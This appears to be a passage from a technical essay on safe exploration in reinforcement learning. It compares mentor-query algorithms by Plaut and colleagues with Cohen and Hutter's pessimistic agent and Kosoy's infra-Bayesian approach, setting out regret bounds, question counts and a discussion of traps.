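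Suppose a million inputs arrive at random between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a risk of catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000 and falls to zero at the section's edges. Knowing which action is safe in one section does not help the agent predict which is safe in the next. If the agent can ask the mentor 1,000 questions, it must guess in at least 9,000 sections and will make about 450,000 risky choices. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 75,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid one.

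The mentor's policy must therefore follow a pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known class of policies that would be learnable if no catastrophe were possible. "Operate if the spot is larger than some size" describes such a class, provided that an adversary can't choose the inputs too precisely. The algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps weights on the candidate policies, much as EXP3 does on arms, and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. This limits how often the agent acts differently from the mentor.
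- It asks for help whenever the input is far from every recorded input for which the mentor took the action it is about to take. This limits the risk from each mistake.

Both the total regret and the share of rounds with a question then fall to zero as the game gets longer. Average regret would not be a strict enough standard, because a small constant risk in each round makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long game.

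An agent could often avoid catastrophe by earning very little reward, so avoiding it is only part of the task. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues adds ordinary rewards and lets each action affect the states that follow. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would earn from the same starting state minus the agent's total. If the mentor would reach Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the regret is T − 1.

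The proof divides the agent's loss into the part from reaching worse states than the mentor and the part from taking worse actions in the states it reaches. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe for every payoff function allowed by the assumptions rarely reaches different kinds of states from the mentor. The reward it loses when it does is at most T times its regret in the catastrophe problem. Since that regret falls to zero, total regret grows more slowly than T.

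Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. These are the figures for questions with all other factors set to 1:

| Dimensions n | Questions in a million rounds | Rounds needed before only one in ten requires a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
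| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 316,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10²² |

A realistic description of a road or a patient needs far more than ten dimensions, so the theorem shows that an agent can eventually become self-sufficient but doesn't guarantee that this will happen within a useful time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that a set of initial examples could improve them considerably. The agent must also measure perfectly how far a new situation is from familiar ones, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem in machine learning.

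They also hope to do without a mentor where mild harm can serve as a warning, as when food poisoning makes someone more careful. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies bandit problems with unbounded rewards in which the agent may abstain. Abstaining protects an agent just as the known arm does, but the agent learns nothing about the button by abstaining. It would have to learn about the button from similar but less dangerous choices.

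### What each design asks of the helper

| | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the helper | Its policy is on the agent's list, and it avoids the disaster in question | It never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | It follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class |
| Conditions on the environment | It is on a list, which may be infinite | It is on a finite list and has finitely many states | Similar states call for similar actions |
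| Comparator | The mentor, from the agent's current position | The best policy | The mentor, from the start |
| Speed of learning | No bound | Regret H^(3/4) | Regret T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithms |

Suppose the button is good but the helper is too timid to press it. In the design by Plaut and colleagues, the agent copies the helper and has no regret, although it earns only half of what it could have. Cohen and Hutter's agent may also stay with the known arm and still match its mentor. Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply, because this helper never takes the best action. Guaranteeing near-optimal payoffs therefore requires a safe helper who sometimes takes the best action.

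None of the designs can protect the agent if the helper presses a trap. All three rely on the helper knowing what the agent doesn't, but leave unexplained how the helper learned it. Kosoy argues that people already have the knowledge for any task a person can do, and that the difficulty lies in transferring it. This is convincing for driving or routine surgery, but much less so for a new technology, where the helper may know no more about the button than the agent does.

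### Traps and incomplete models

The pessimistic agent resembles an infra-Bayesian one, since both plan for the worst case over a set of possibilities. Cohen and Kosoy have discussed whether they address the same problem, and Kosoy thought the two approaches were very different. Pessimism is a way to avoid traps, but its theorems assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers. Infra-Bayesianism drops that assumption, and Kosoy regarded traps as, to a first approximation, a separate issue. Cohen agreed that the theorems differ but replied that the two kinds of agent choose actions similarly. Kosoy accepted that both use maximin and thought there might be a way to merge them.

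The button example supports Kosoy's distinction. If "good" and "trap" are separate hypotheses, no agent can keep its infra-Bayesian regret low under both. If the designer pools them, never pressing has no regret, because the pooled hypothesis guarantees only 0.5 a round. The agent is then safe, but only because of how the designer grouped the hypotheses. Pessimism's safety bound, by contrast, divides by the true model's initial probability, so it guarantees nothing if the list omits the true model. A theory that combined the two approaches would need a safety theorem for hypotheses that describe only part of the world.
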